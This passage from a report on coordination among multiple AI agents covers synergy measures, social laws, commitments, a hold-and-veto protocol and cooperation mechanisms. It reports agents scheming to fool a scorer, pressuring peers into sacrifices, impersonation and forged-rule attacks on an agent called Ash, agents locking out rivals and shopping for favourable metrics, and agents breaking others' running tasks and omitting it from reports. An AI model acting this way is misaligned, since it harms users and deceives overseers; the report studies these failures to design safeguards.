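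### Does a group coordinate beyond its members' separate behaviour?

In all these games, agents succeed by converging. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025, revised 2026) uses a game in which they also need to differ. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many agents there are.

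If ten agents always make the same guess, their sum is a multiple of ten. With a target of 305, their sum can alternate between 300 and 310 forever. Five agents guessing 30 and five guessing 31 would solve it, but no agent can tell which group it should be in. This is the same symmetry problem that made copies of Claude pick the same branch name.

Riedl compared three prompts, using 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third combined personas with an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

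To measure coordination, Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that agents provide together but not separately. Suppose two agents each toss a coin and win if the coins match. Knowing one coin is no help in predicting the result, but knowing both settles it. One of the tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess (measured from an equal share of the target), and t is the round. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. The sum counts overlapping information more than once, so S can be negative even when the group has some synergy.

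Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, in which any real coordination should disappear. Only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance should produce. The evidence for synergy comes from tests that pool many groups, and these were significant for all three prompts.

The three prompts changed how agents coordinated but made no significant difference to how often groups found the target. Personas made agents' behaviour differ more consistently, and the instruction to think about others increased this further. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only when agents had that instruction. Synergy predicted success only in groups whose members also had overlapping information. Riedl interprets this overlap as working towards the same goal.

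Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, though Qwen3's agents sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly. Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop oscillating. Thinking about others can therefore help agents to differ, as it seemed to help Gemini with the forks, but it can also stop them from acting. Riedl used one task and didn't test whether a group does better than a single agent, so the measure can't yet be used to decide whether a group is worth running.

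### Long tasks, unequal roles and real stakes

An agent in the naming game makes one short choice at a time and remembers its last few interactions, whereas the agents on the July board worked for days, and a newcomer could read thousands of old messages. A written record may let a convention spread much faster than chance meetings would, since one post can reach everyone. The record may also preserve a bad convention after the agents that started it have gone.

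Agents in these games have nearly equal roles. In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, every pair of agents is equally likely to meet. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents on networks, but each agent still has exactly three neighbours. On the July board, one organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its choice of label would probably have had more influence than that of an agent that posted once, so the share of committed agents needed to change a convention there could be far below 20%.

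The letters are also equally good options, and agents can switch between them without penalty. Mailboxes, by contrast, were better than a crowded main list, but only if the other agent looked in them. Suppose a successful exchange earns 2 points through a mailbox and 1 through the main list, and an exchange fails if the agents use different places. Mailboxes are then better only when more than a third of an agent's partners use them. A better convention can therefore fail to start, and an agent that switches too early loses messages.

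Losing 50 points has no effect outside the game, so good behaviour in a game is weak evidence that an agent would make a real sacrifice, such as giving up a file, a server or its only chance to finish a task. Researchers could test this with the coding tasks that developers already give to groups of agents, by making a shared rule delay some agents' work and measuring how many still follow it.

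## Can these norms be written as designed protocols?

The agents on the July board had to work out for themselves when a hold or a veto counted, and many broke some of the holds. A designer can settle such questions before the agents start. Researchers were writing rules for artificial agents by the early 1990s, long before language-model agents existed. Some of these rules forbid actions in advance, some impose duties with deadlines and penalties, and others record what one agent owes another.

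### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, imagined a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with its own programmer. No programmer could plan for every encounter, and robots that negotiated each one might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law, which is a restriction on the robots' actions, chosen by designers in advance and obeyed by every robot. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

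Their main example is a grid of n by n points, on which two robots collide if they occupy the same point. If the robots can't sense one another, a simple law makes them all follow one fixed loop through every point. Robots that start at different points always stay the same distance apart, so they never collide, and each of them reaches any point within n² steps. But the law is very slow. On a 10 by 10 grid, a robot needs 99 moves to reach the point just behind it.

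If robots can sense others one step away, a more complicated law works much better. It adds a network of one-way streets, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, and sets special rules for the blocks between the streets. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip that takes a lone robot t steps takes about t + 2n steps under this law, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long. Each robot can still plan its own route.

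In formal terms, a constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids action a in every state where φ is true, and a social law is a set of constraints with at most one for each action. A law for agents that share a file might contain this constraint:

(write to utils.py, another agent has a valid lease on utils.py)

The designer looks for a law that lets every agent plan a route from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The law has to stop agents from ruining one another's plans without restricting any agent so much that it has no plan left. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. But the designer only has to find the law once, and Shoham and Tennenholtz identified conditions that make the problem easier.

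All this assumes that agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that some laws may seem irrational when each agent has a different designer.

### Norms with deadlines and sanctions

Other researchers write norms for agents that may disobey. In Alechina, Dastani and Logan's *Reasoning about Normative Update*, a norm takes effect when some condition becomes true. It then imposes an obligation or a prohibition on an agent until a deadline, and an agent that violates it receives a sanction. A norm for a shared task list might look like this:

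- Condition: an agent claims a task.
- Obligation: the agent posts a result or gives up the claim.
- Deadline: one hour after the claim.
- Sanction: the agent loses the task and can't claim another for an hour.

A prohibition has the same parts. For example, agents must not edit a program while its final tests are running. A permission can make an exception to the prohibition, such as letting the program's owner fix a security hole during the tests. The designer then has to state that the permission overrides the prohibition, or agents will have two conflicting rules.

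*Norms in Multiagent Systems*, by Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, stresses that designers must translate such norms into something a system can carry out. This is difficult partly because compliance can be hard to verify. A program can easily check whether an agent posted a result within an hour, but not whether the result is any good, so an agent could satisfy the norm above by posting an empty file.

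### Commitments

Social laws and norms usually apply to everyone, whereas a commitment is something one agent owes another. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes it as C(x, y, G, p). Here x is the debtor, y is the creditor, G is the group whose rules apply, and p is the condition that x has to bring about. Suppose agent A commits to agent B that test results for B's patch will appear on the message board. Singh defines six operations:

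| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Create | A promises B the test results |
| Discharge | The results appear on the board |
| Cancel | A withdraws its promise, if the group's rules allow it |
| Release | B or the group tells A that it no longer has to test the patch |
| Delegate | Agent C takes over the testing from A |
| Assign | B hands its patch to agent D, and A now owes the results to D |

Singh considers the rules for cancelling a commitment as important as the conditions for meeting it. In two-phase commit, an agent can't withdraw once it has reported that it is prepared. Singh criticises databases for making commitments irrevocable in this way, because agents need more flexibility.

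Later versions add a condition that must be met first. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a commitment's life cycle as a state machine, which is a set of states and the steps between them. Suppose A commits to testing the patch if B delivers it by noon. If B misses the deadline, the commitment expires. If A withdraws before B delivers, the commitment ends without a violation, but withdrawing afterwards violates it.

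*Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* defines whole protocols in terms of commitments, treating each action as an operation on those commitments. This lets an agent work out what a step is for. For instance, if the test results are already on the board, A has met its commitment and doesn't need to wait for a formal request.

Agents can still disagree about which commitments exist. If B sends its patch at 11:59 and the message reaches A at 12:01, B may count on A's tests while A treats its offer as expired. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) proposes message patterns and rules that prevent such disagreements. A simpler solution is to let a single server decide when messages arrived, though every agent then depends on that server.

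Commitments suit language models because nobody has to know what an agent believes or intends. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objected to languages that define messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, since nobody can determine these uniformly across different kinds of agents. With a commitment, anyone who can read the board can check whether A's results are there.

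### Preventing a breach or punishing it

*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, discusses how a designer can get agents to comply with a norm. The designer can make it impossible to break the norm, which researchers call regimentation, or detect and punish violations.

Whether punishment works depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. If an agent saves 20 minutes by ignoring a hold and the system detects half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 40 minutes to deter it. In general, an agent has no reason to break the rule if ds > g, where d is the probability of being caught, s is the loss if caught and g is the gain from the breach.

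This calculation holds only if agents respond to penalties, which is doubtful for language models. An agent whose run ends before the penalty arrives loses nothing. Its successor may start with a fresh context and not know why it has no access to a server. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, some models even contributed less when agents could punish one another.

Prevention doesn't depend on agents' motives, so it is the better choice when nobody can undo the harm. But it also stops helpful breaches. On the July board, agent D replaced a missing file that only B was supposed to write, and B later thanked it. A server that accepted writes only from B would have left the file missing. As a compromise, the server could let another agent write in an emergency, but notify the owner and keep the old version.

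### A protocol for holds and vetoes

Suppose agents A, B and C run tests on a shared server that agent O owns, and A wants to restart it to install an update. A program called the registry records the state of each proposal, keeps the time and handles one message at a time. The server accepts restart commands only from the registry.

A proposal can be in one of six states:

| State | Meaning | Time limit |
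|---|---|---|
| Open | Other agents can object | 5 minutes |
| Held | At least one hold stands | 20 minutes for each hold |
| Cleared | A may restart the server | 2 minutes |
| Vetoed | O has refused | Final |
| Done | The restart has begun | Final |
| Lapsed | A didn't restart the server in time | Final |

The permitted steps are:

| Step | Who can take it | Change of state |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Any agent | New proposal → Open |
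| Hold | B, C or O, once each per proposal | Open or Held → Held |
| Lift a hold | The agent that placed it, or O | Held → Open, if no other hold stands |
| Expire a hold | The registry, after 20 minutes | Held → Open, if no other hold stands |
| Veto | O | Open, Held or Cleared → Vetoed |
| Go | The registry, after 5 minutes in Open | Open → Cleared |
| Restart | A, through the registry | Cleared → Done |
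| Expire the permission | The registry, after 2 minutes | Cleared → Lapsed |

The five-minute objection period starts again whenever a proposal returns to Open. The registry accepts only one unfinished proposal to restart the server at a time, so another agent can't bypass B's hold by making its own. After a veto, it accepts no further proposal until O allows one. The registry also keeps the time, so A can't shorten the objection period to 40 seconds, as one agent on the July board did. The right length for the period still depends on how often possible objectors check for proposals.

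The safety property is that no restart begins while a valid hold stands. The property follows because a hold stands only when the proposal is in the Held state, a restart can begin only from Cleared, and the only unfinished proposal can't be in both states at once. The registry has to check the state and start the restart in a single step. If the network can delay the restart command, a new hold may be in place by the time it arrives, so the system also needs something like a fencing token.

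The liveness property is that no hold lasts for ever. Here is a run with and without the rule that holds expire:

| Time | Event | With expiry | Without expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A proposes a restart | Open | Open |
| 10:02 | B places a hold because its test is running | Held | Held |
| 10:05 | B crashes | Held | Held |
| 10:22 | B's hold has stood for 20 minutes | Open | Held |
| 10:27 | Nobody has objected for another five minutes | Cleared | Held |
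| 10:28 | A asks for the restart | Done | Held; the registry refuses |
| Next day | A asks again | No longer needed | Held; the registry refuses |

Without expiry, the protocol is still safe, because the server never restarts during a hold. But the proposal can stay in Held forever without breaking any of the remaining rules. O could lift the hold, but no rule requires it to, so the protocol no longer guarantees liveness.

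Even with expiry, the liveness property alone does not rule out endless delay. B could place a new hold each time the old one expired, and A might never get to restart the server. The limit of one hold per agent prevents this. With k possible objectors, a proposal can spend at most 20k minutes in Held and 5(k + 1) minutes in Open. If the possible objectors are B, C and O, A therefore gets permission or a veto within 80 minutes, provided the registry keeps running.

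Expiry also means B can lose its work if nobody else objects and its test still needs 40 minutes when it places the hold. The safety property covers only valid holds, so it doesn't guarantee that tests will finish. For irreversible actions, the protocol could let only O clear a proposal, but A might then wait forever.

Because the protocol has only six states, a developer can use a program called a model checker to try every possible order of steps. This is a big advantage over a norm that exists only in agents' messages.

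### What language models add to the difficulty

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) name three properties of language-model agents that violate the assumptions of older coordination theory. An agent may respond differently to the same input, its messages are free text with no guaranteed format, and the meaning of those messages can drift as agents pass them on.

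Suppose B writes, "Please don't restart the test server before my run ends at 10:40." C tells A that B is using the server this morning, and A tells D that the server is busy today. Each summary is reasonable, but D doesn't learn which action B wanted to prevent or when the hold ends. Free text can also be ambiguous from the start, as with "I'd rather you waited", which might be a hold or just an opinion.

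The designer can avoid much of this by making a tool call the only way to place a hold. B would call the tool with the number of A's proposal, and the registry would treat anything B wrote on the board as a comment. However, B might announce a hold on the board but fail to call the tool, and the registry would then clear the restart while B acted as if its hold were in place. The control program could look for such announcements and remind B to make the call.

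Agents may also fail to follow a specification they have read. If an agent follows a rule 99% of the time and its lapses are independent, it has only a 37% chance of following the rule 100 times in a row. The most important guarantees should therefore depend on agents as little as possible. In the protocol above, safety depends only on the registry and the server, as long as A has no other way to restart the server, such as stopping its processes directly. But the protocol can't ensure that B realises it needs a hold, or that O recognises a faulty update.

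### What communication standards leave open

Two widely known standards let agents built by different developers work together. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to let agents pass tasks to each other.

The 2025 versions of A2A give each task an identifier and a state, such as working, completed, cancelled or rejected. An agent that has handed over a task can follow its progress and ask to cancel it. These features help settle who is working on a task, but not who owns the files the task changes, so two agents with separate tasks can still overwrite each other's work.

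The 2025 versions of MCP let a server describe its tools and mark each as read-only or potentially destructive. These marks are only hints, and the standard has no general lock, hold or veto. Developers could expose the registry as MCP tools, which would give every agent the same way to place a hold. They would still have to make the server refuse restarts that the registry hadn't cleared.

### Can a specification predict how agents will fail?

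Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that developers should specify coordination as a separate layer, which they can change without changing the agents or the information available to them. The specification covers seven things:

- which agents there are, and the format of their inputs and outputs
- who can send messages to whom
- who makes which decisions
- when agents act
- how the system combines their outputs
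- when the work ends
- what happens when an agent fails

Developers could then predict how a system would go wrong before running it. To test this, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. All the questions were resolved after the model's training data ended. They kept the model, tools and basic prompt the same, turned off web search and compared five arrangements:

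- Ensemble: three agents make separate forecasts, and the system averages them.
- Debate: three agents read one another's forecasts and revise their own.
- Orchestrator: a planner gives parts of the question to specialists and combines their answers.
- Pipeline: three stages, such as research, analysis and forecasting, run in order.
- Consensus: three agents revise their forecasts until they nearly agree or run out of rounds.

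They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and lower scores are better. The average score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high if, for example, events the agents consider 80% likely happen only half the time. Discrimination is high if the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

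| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

The market's own prices scored 0.152, slightly better than any of the arrangements. This isn't surprising, because the agents could see those prices but had no newer information to improve on them.

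Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted the calibration error and discrimination of each arrangement, and they count three of the five predictions as upheld. I think this is generous. The prediction for debate, one of the three, was only partly right. They predicted that consensus would have very low calibration error around the value the agents agreed on, but its calibration error against real outcomes was the highest of the five. They also predicted low calibration error for the orchestrator, which had the second highest.

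None of the ten pairwise differences in Brier score was statistically significant. The results hint most strongly that consensus did worse than the other arrangements, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm this. On one question, for example, the consensus agents settled on a 35% chance that an actress would be nominated for an award, while the other four arrangements gave her 83–87%, and she was nominated.

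The orchestrator and debate arrangements used two to three times as many tokens as the ensemble without scoring better, though more efficient software could narrow the gap. The reported token counts are inconsistent, because the researchers say that no arrangement reached a safety limit of 12,000 tokens per question, but every arrangement averaged more than 15,000.

The seven-part list is a useful checklist for any protocol, and the hold protocol needs to address most of its items. But the experiment only tested ways of combining forecasts. The agents shared no files and had no reason to break the rules, so the results can't show whether a specification would predict conflicts over a shared server.

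### Can rules make cooperation worthwhile?

When agents work for different people, a designer can also try to make cooperation pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of doing this in a paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They told each agent to earn as many points as possible for itself in four games:

- Prisoner's dilemma: two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.
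- Public goods game: three agents each choose whether to contribute to a pot that benefits all of them.
- Traveller's dilemma: two agents each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, but the agent that named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2.
- Trust game: one agent decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

In each game, all the agents would do better if everyone cooperated, but self-interest leads them away from that outcome. The prisoner's dilemma shows how each mechanism can change this:

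- Repetition: after each round, there is an 80% chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If both agents keep cooperating, each earns 10 points on average. An agent that defects from the start, against a partner that then defects for ever, earns 3 + 4 = 7.
- Reputation: agents change partners every round but see a record of the new partner's recent games. A fuller version also covers the games of that partner's earlier partners.
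- Mediation: agents can let a third party choose for them. The mediator might cooperate if both agents delegate to it and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself.
- Contracts: agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2 points, it ends up with 1 and the partner with 2. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

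Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish agents. Repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough, and the proof for reputation requires the fuller record. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so only an experiment can show which outcome agents will reach.

They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 against one another and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In the scores below, 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common:

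| Mechanism | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Defecting was usually the best way to follow their instructions, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the models are uncooperative. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured the models that cooperated well. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, closely followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Qwen3-30B was clearly weaker, and GPT-4o came last.

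The agents wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and all of them voted. Each agent then chose whether to accept the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B didn't consistently delegate, which helps explain why contracts scored higher than mediation when there were equal numbers of each model. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Contracts for the trust game were harder to write, and Claude succeeded 83% of the time and the other models 50–67%. But the group needed only one good proposal, as long as the others voted for it and accepted it. This is encouraging for designed protocols, because a designer can provide the procedure and leave agents to fill in the details.

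The poor results for reputation suggest that a record of past behaviour isn't enough on its own. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that models may find contracts and mediators easier to understand, but warns that the ranking applies to the particular versions tested. Reputation might work better if agents could first agree on how to interpret one another's records, much as they voted on contracts.

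Contracts are also easier to write when every outcome has a known value in points. A contract for the test server would have to set compensation for interrupting B's test, but B may not know the test's value until it sees the result.

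## How can coordination rules be forged, coerced or abused?

Contracts worked well in CoopEval partly because the software always tracked which agent had accepted what. On a board where anyone can post under any name, an agent can forge an acceptance, a go-ahead or a veto. Agents can also abuse a rule without forgery, for example by holding another agent to a promise that has become ruinous.

### Forged names

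The July message board let any agent post under any name. At about 07:00 UTC on July 13, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted under another agent's name and triggered an action by mistake. A different agent suspected malice and reasoned that "names can be posted by anyone". Within about an hour, agents were signing messages and checking one another's signatures.

An agent called CDA23 announced that future go-aheads would need a signature. CDA23 was coordinating much of that day's hacking, and METR believes it wanted a way to prove its identity when it gave holds, go-aheads and vetoes. The scheme used Ed25519, a standard signature method, and worked like this:

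1. An agent generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it posts with its name.
2. For each important message, it calculates a signature from the text and the private key, and adds the signature to the end.
3. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the text.

Without the private key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes the check. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with that key signed exactly this text. This stops some tricks but not others:

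| Trick | Does checking the signature expose it? |
|---|---|
| Posting a go-ahead in CDA23's name | Yes |
| Changing a word in CDA23's signed message | Yes |
| Posting CDA23's old go-ahead again | Only if the signed text includes a time or a number |
| Being the first to post a key under someone else's name | No |
| Signing a false report or a harmful order with one's own key | No |

The fourth trick works because the agents had no root of trust, a party that everyone already trusts to confirm which key belongs to whom. If an impostor had posted the first key under the name CDA23, its messages would have passed every check and the real CDA23's would have failed. The scheme could only show that later messages came from whoever had posted the key. That was enough to prevent another honest mix-up, but it is weak protection against an agent that plans ahead. Also, an agent that lost its private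 key when its machine was reset could no longer prove that it was the same agent.

By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. These made up under 1% of the week's messages, but the scheme was less than a day old. One agent created its keys only for high-stakes go-aheads and acknowledgements, which sensibly limits the extra work.

Some agents didn't verify signatures. One considered verifying a signature, noted that the message appeared to be signed by an agent called FreshX, and ran the script the message concerned. It then reported acting "per SIGNED" authorisation. An unchecked signature may be worse than none, because other agents could read that report and assume somebody had verified the order.

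A designer can fix both weaknesses. The program that launches the agents can create a key pair for each one and publish the public keys, which provides the root of trust. The control programs can then sign and check messages automatically, so no model has to remember to do it or see a private key. But a signature proves only which agent sent an order, not whether someone talked that agent into sending it.

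### Forged owners and forged rules

People can impersonate an agent's owner as well. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to mislead six agents. The agents had email accounts, their own storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The study was exploratory, so it shows that certain failures happen but not how often.

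An agent called Ash refused to give a researcher sensitive information and referred the request to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their display name to Chris and asked again. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. In that channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the impostor as its owner. On the impostor's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. The impostor was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

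Ash's method of checking identity relied on conversation history that was missing from the new channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every channel. This would work on Discord, but other services may not have such an ID. A check by the control program would be safer, because the agent could not skip it.

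In a second attack, a researcher forged the rules themselves. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it, and the researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in special ways. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the researcher had added them to a list of banned members, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

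Ash had agreed to a constitution that the researcher could later change without its agreement. Signing the exact text would have prevented this, because any later edit would have made the signature invalid. Ash would then have had to decide whether to accept the new version, or the control program could have allowed only the owner to decide.

### Pressure to keep a promise

Agents on the July board expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and they needed volunteers for experiments to find out how it worked and how to fool it. These experiments could ruin the volunteer's own task. In one kind, an agent took down the program it was supposed to break into so that the system might replace it with an easier version the agents had prepared. If no replacement came, the agent would almost certainly fail.

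The board's main organiser made some long-running agents recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and METR found that they sometimes applied significant pressure. They usually argued that the recruit had nothing to lose. The agents had worked out the "flag", the data that proves a successful break-in, without breaking in. They believed the scorer would reject an agent's answer if the flag had appeared in its transcript, and they called such an agent "poisoned".

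The agent KAM1196A had promised to run a takedown experiment but later tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, told KAM1196A that it was poisoned anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". In its reasoning, KAM1196A mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but also continuity and fairness, and it decided to go ahead. METR couldn't confirm that it did. A third agent, EARLY[big] (name partly redacted), still had a very large budget when others urged it to sacrifice its run. It hesitated, then concluded that its own prospects might already be close to nothing. The outcome of that experiment is also unknown.

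Some recruits did not give in to pressure. An agent called 49903 had invented a way to make the scorer reveal itself, but it deleted its own version minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high. Some organisers also chose not to apply pressure. One told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", which at least made the consequence clear and left the choice to the volunteer.

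The argument that recruits had nothing to lose was wrong. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The recruiters seem to have believed their own argument, so they pressured recruits through a shared mistake rather than a trick.

A simple calculation shows how much depended on that mistake. Suppose an experiment succeeds with probability s and would then let n other agents pass who would otherwise fail. If the volunteer's own chance of passing is q, and the experiment would reduce it to zero, the group gains on average only if

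sn > q.

With 300 agents to save and a 5% chance of success, the expected gain is 15 passes, more than any single agent's task is worth. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected gain falls to 0.3 passes, and the experiment is worthwhile only if q, the agent's chance of passing its own task, is below 30%. The recruiters assumed that q was zero, which justifies any experiment that has some chance of success. For an agent that could have submitted its flag, q was close to 1.

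Promises are useful because other agents can plan around them, so a promise that can be dropped at will is of little use. But in this case KAM1196A alone would bear the loss, while the agents that insisted on the promise would share the benefit. In Singh's terms, the creditors had a strong incentive not to release the debtor. A commitment gives leverage over the debtor when those who gain from it also decide whether to release the debtor, especially if the debtor has since learned that the loss is larger or the benefit smaller than it thought.

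Nobody on the board threatened the recruits, so "coercion" is a strong word for the pressure they faced. The pressure worked because the agents already tended to keep promises and help their peers, which also made them good at sharing work.

Ash gave in to similar pressure from a person. It had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected each concession as too small, and Ash eventually deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but kept answering. The original complaint was justified, which made the later demands harder to refuse. Ash finally refused to delete its whole memory, and it kept its promise to leave only until Chris told it that the server belonged to Ash.

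Chris could end the episode with one message because he had authority over Ash and nothing to gain from its concessions. A protocol can likewise let someone outside the bargain release an agent from its promise. It can also require each promise to specify the largest loss it covers, when it expires and what new information cancels it. Before an agent makes a sacrifice it can't reverse, such as ending its own run, the control program could require a person's approval.

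### Three agents and one server

Agents with administrator rights on a machine don't have to persuade anyone. In the server conflict mentioned earlier, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program in three different languages. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and gave the agents four hours in each episode.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own code so that rivals would leave it alone. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended: one agent locked the others out (force), all but one stopped taking part (passivity), all three agreed on a solution (truce), or the conflict was never settled.

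| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all, with dozens still unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by a lockout that later gave way to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, sometimes after a lockout |

Mythos 5's impressive result describes only how the episodes ended. The two Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. An agent that does this negotiates from a strong position, and in real use the lockout could already have interrupted someone's work. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action faster.

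In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. This was the right solution because the conflict came from the agents' three orders, which were each legitimate but incompatible, so goodwill among the agents could not resolve it.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament. They rewrote the program in each language, measured its performance and agreed that the fastest version would win. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, chose measures that would look neutral and probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat gracefully and gave up the task their users had set them.

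The tournament had two faults. First, an agent that could predict the winner helped choose the test. The agents could have avoided this by letting a person choose the measures, or by drawing lots. Second, the losing agents gave up choices that belonged to their users. A user who wanted the program in Go may have had a reason unrelated to speed, such as a team that knows only Go. Anthropic counts any solution that all the agents accept as a truce, so the 98% may include episodes in which two of the three users lost without anyone asking them.

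### Who may displace a running task?

An agent can use force even when it has no rival. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a resource they need is already in use. In each of 268 cases, a running task was using a resource such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room, and an agent had to complete a second task that needed it. The researchers checked that the second task failed while the first was running and worked once the first released the resource.

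Across 17 models, agents completed their own task and broke an existing one in 44.5% of runs. One agent stopped a running program to free a graphics processor for training a model. Another cancelled a team's regular meeting to book the room for a client. In 31.9% of those runs, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor its response in its final report. Every case was designed to contain a conflict, so agents would break other tasks much less often in ordinary work. These omissions are still a serious problem because the owner of the broken task may not find out why it stopped.

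Telling agents not to affect existing tasks reduced the takeovers but didn't end them. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a program between the agent and the resource. Its main idea is that being able to stop a task, as an agent with an administrator's password is, doesn't give the agent the right to stop it, so the program checks that right separately.

Each protected resource has a lease that records which task holds it, on whose behalf, until when, and how to test whether that task is still working properly. When an agent wants to act, LeaseGuard does the following:

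1. It works out which resource the action would really affect, even if the agent uses another name for it.
2. It looks for valid leases on that resource and tests whether their holders are still healthy.
3. It classifies the action as harmless, slowing the holder down or destroying its work.
4. It allows harmless actions and limits those that would slow the holder down, if a safe limit exists.
5. It refuses a destructive action unless the agent has a special permission, and suggests an alternative or tells the agent to wait.

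The permission works once, for one agent, one operation and one resource, and it expires. In formal terms, let a be an action, s the current state of the system, ℓ a lease held by task A, and H(s) the statement that A is healthy in state s. LeaseGuard's guarantee is

Admit(a) ∧ Active(ℓ) ∧ H(s) ∧ Foreign(a, ℓ) ∧ ¬Override(a, ℓ) ⇒ H(after a).

If A is healthy and has a valid lease, any action by another task that LeaseGuard admits without a special permission must leave A healthy. This is a safety property, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever finish.

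Zhu and colleagues compared five arrangements on 60 new cases with two small models, which gives 120 trials for each arrangement. These are the averages over both models:

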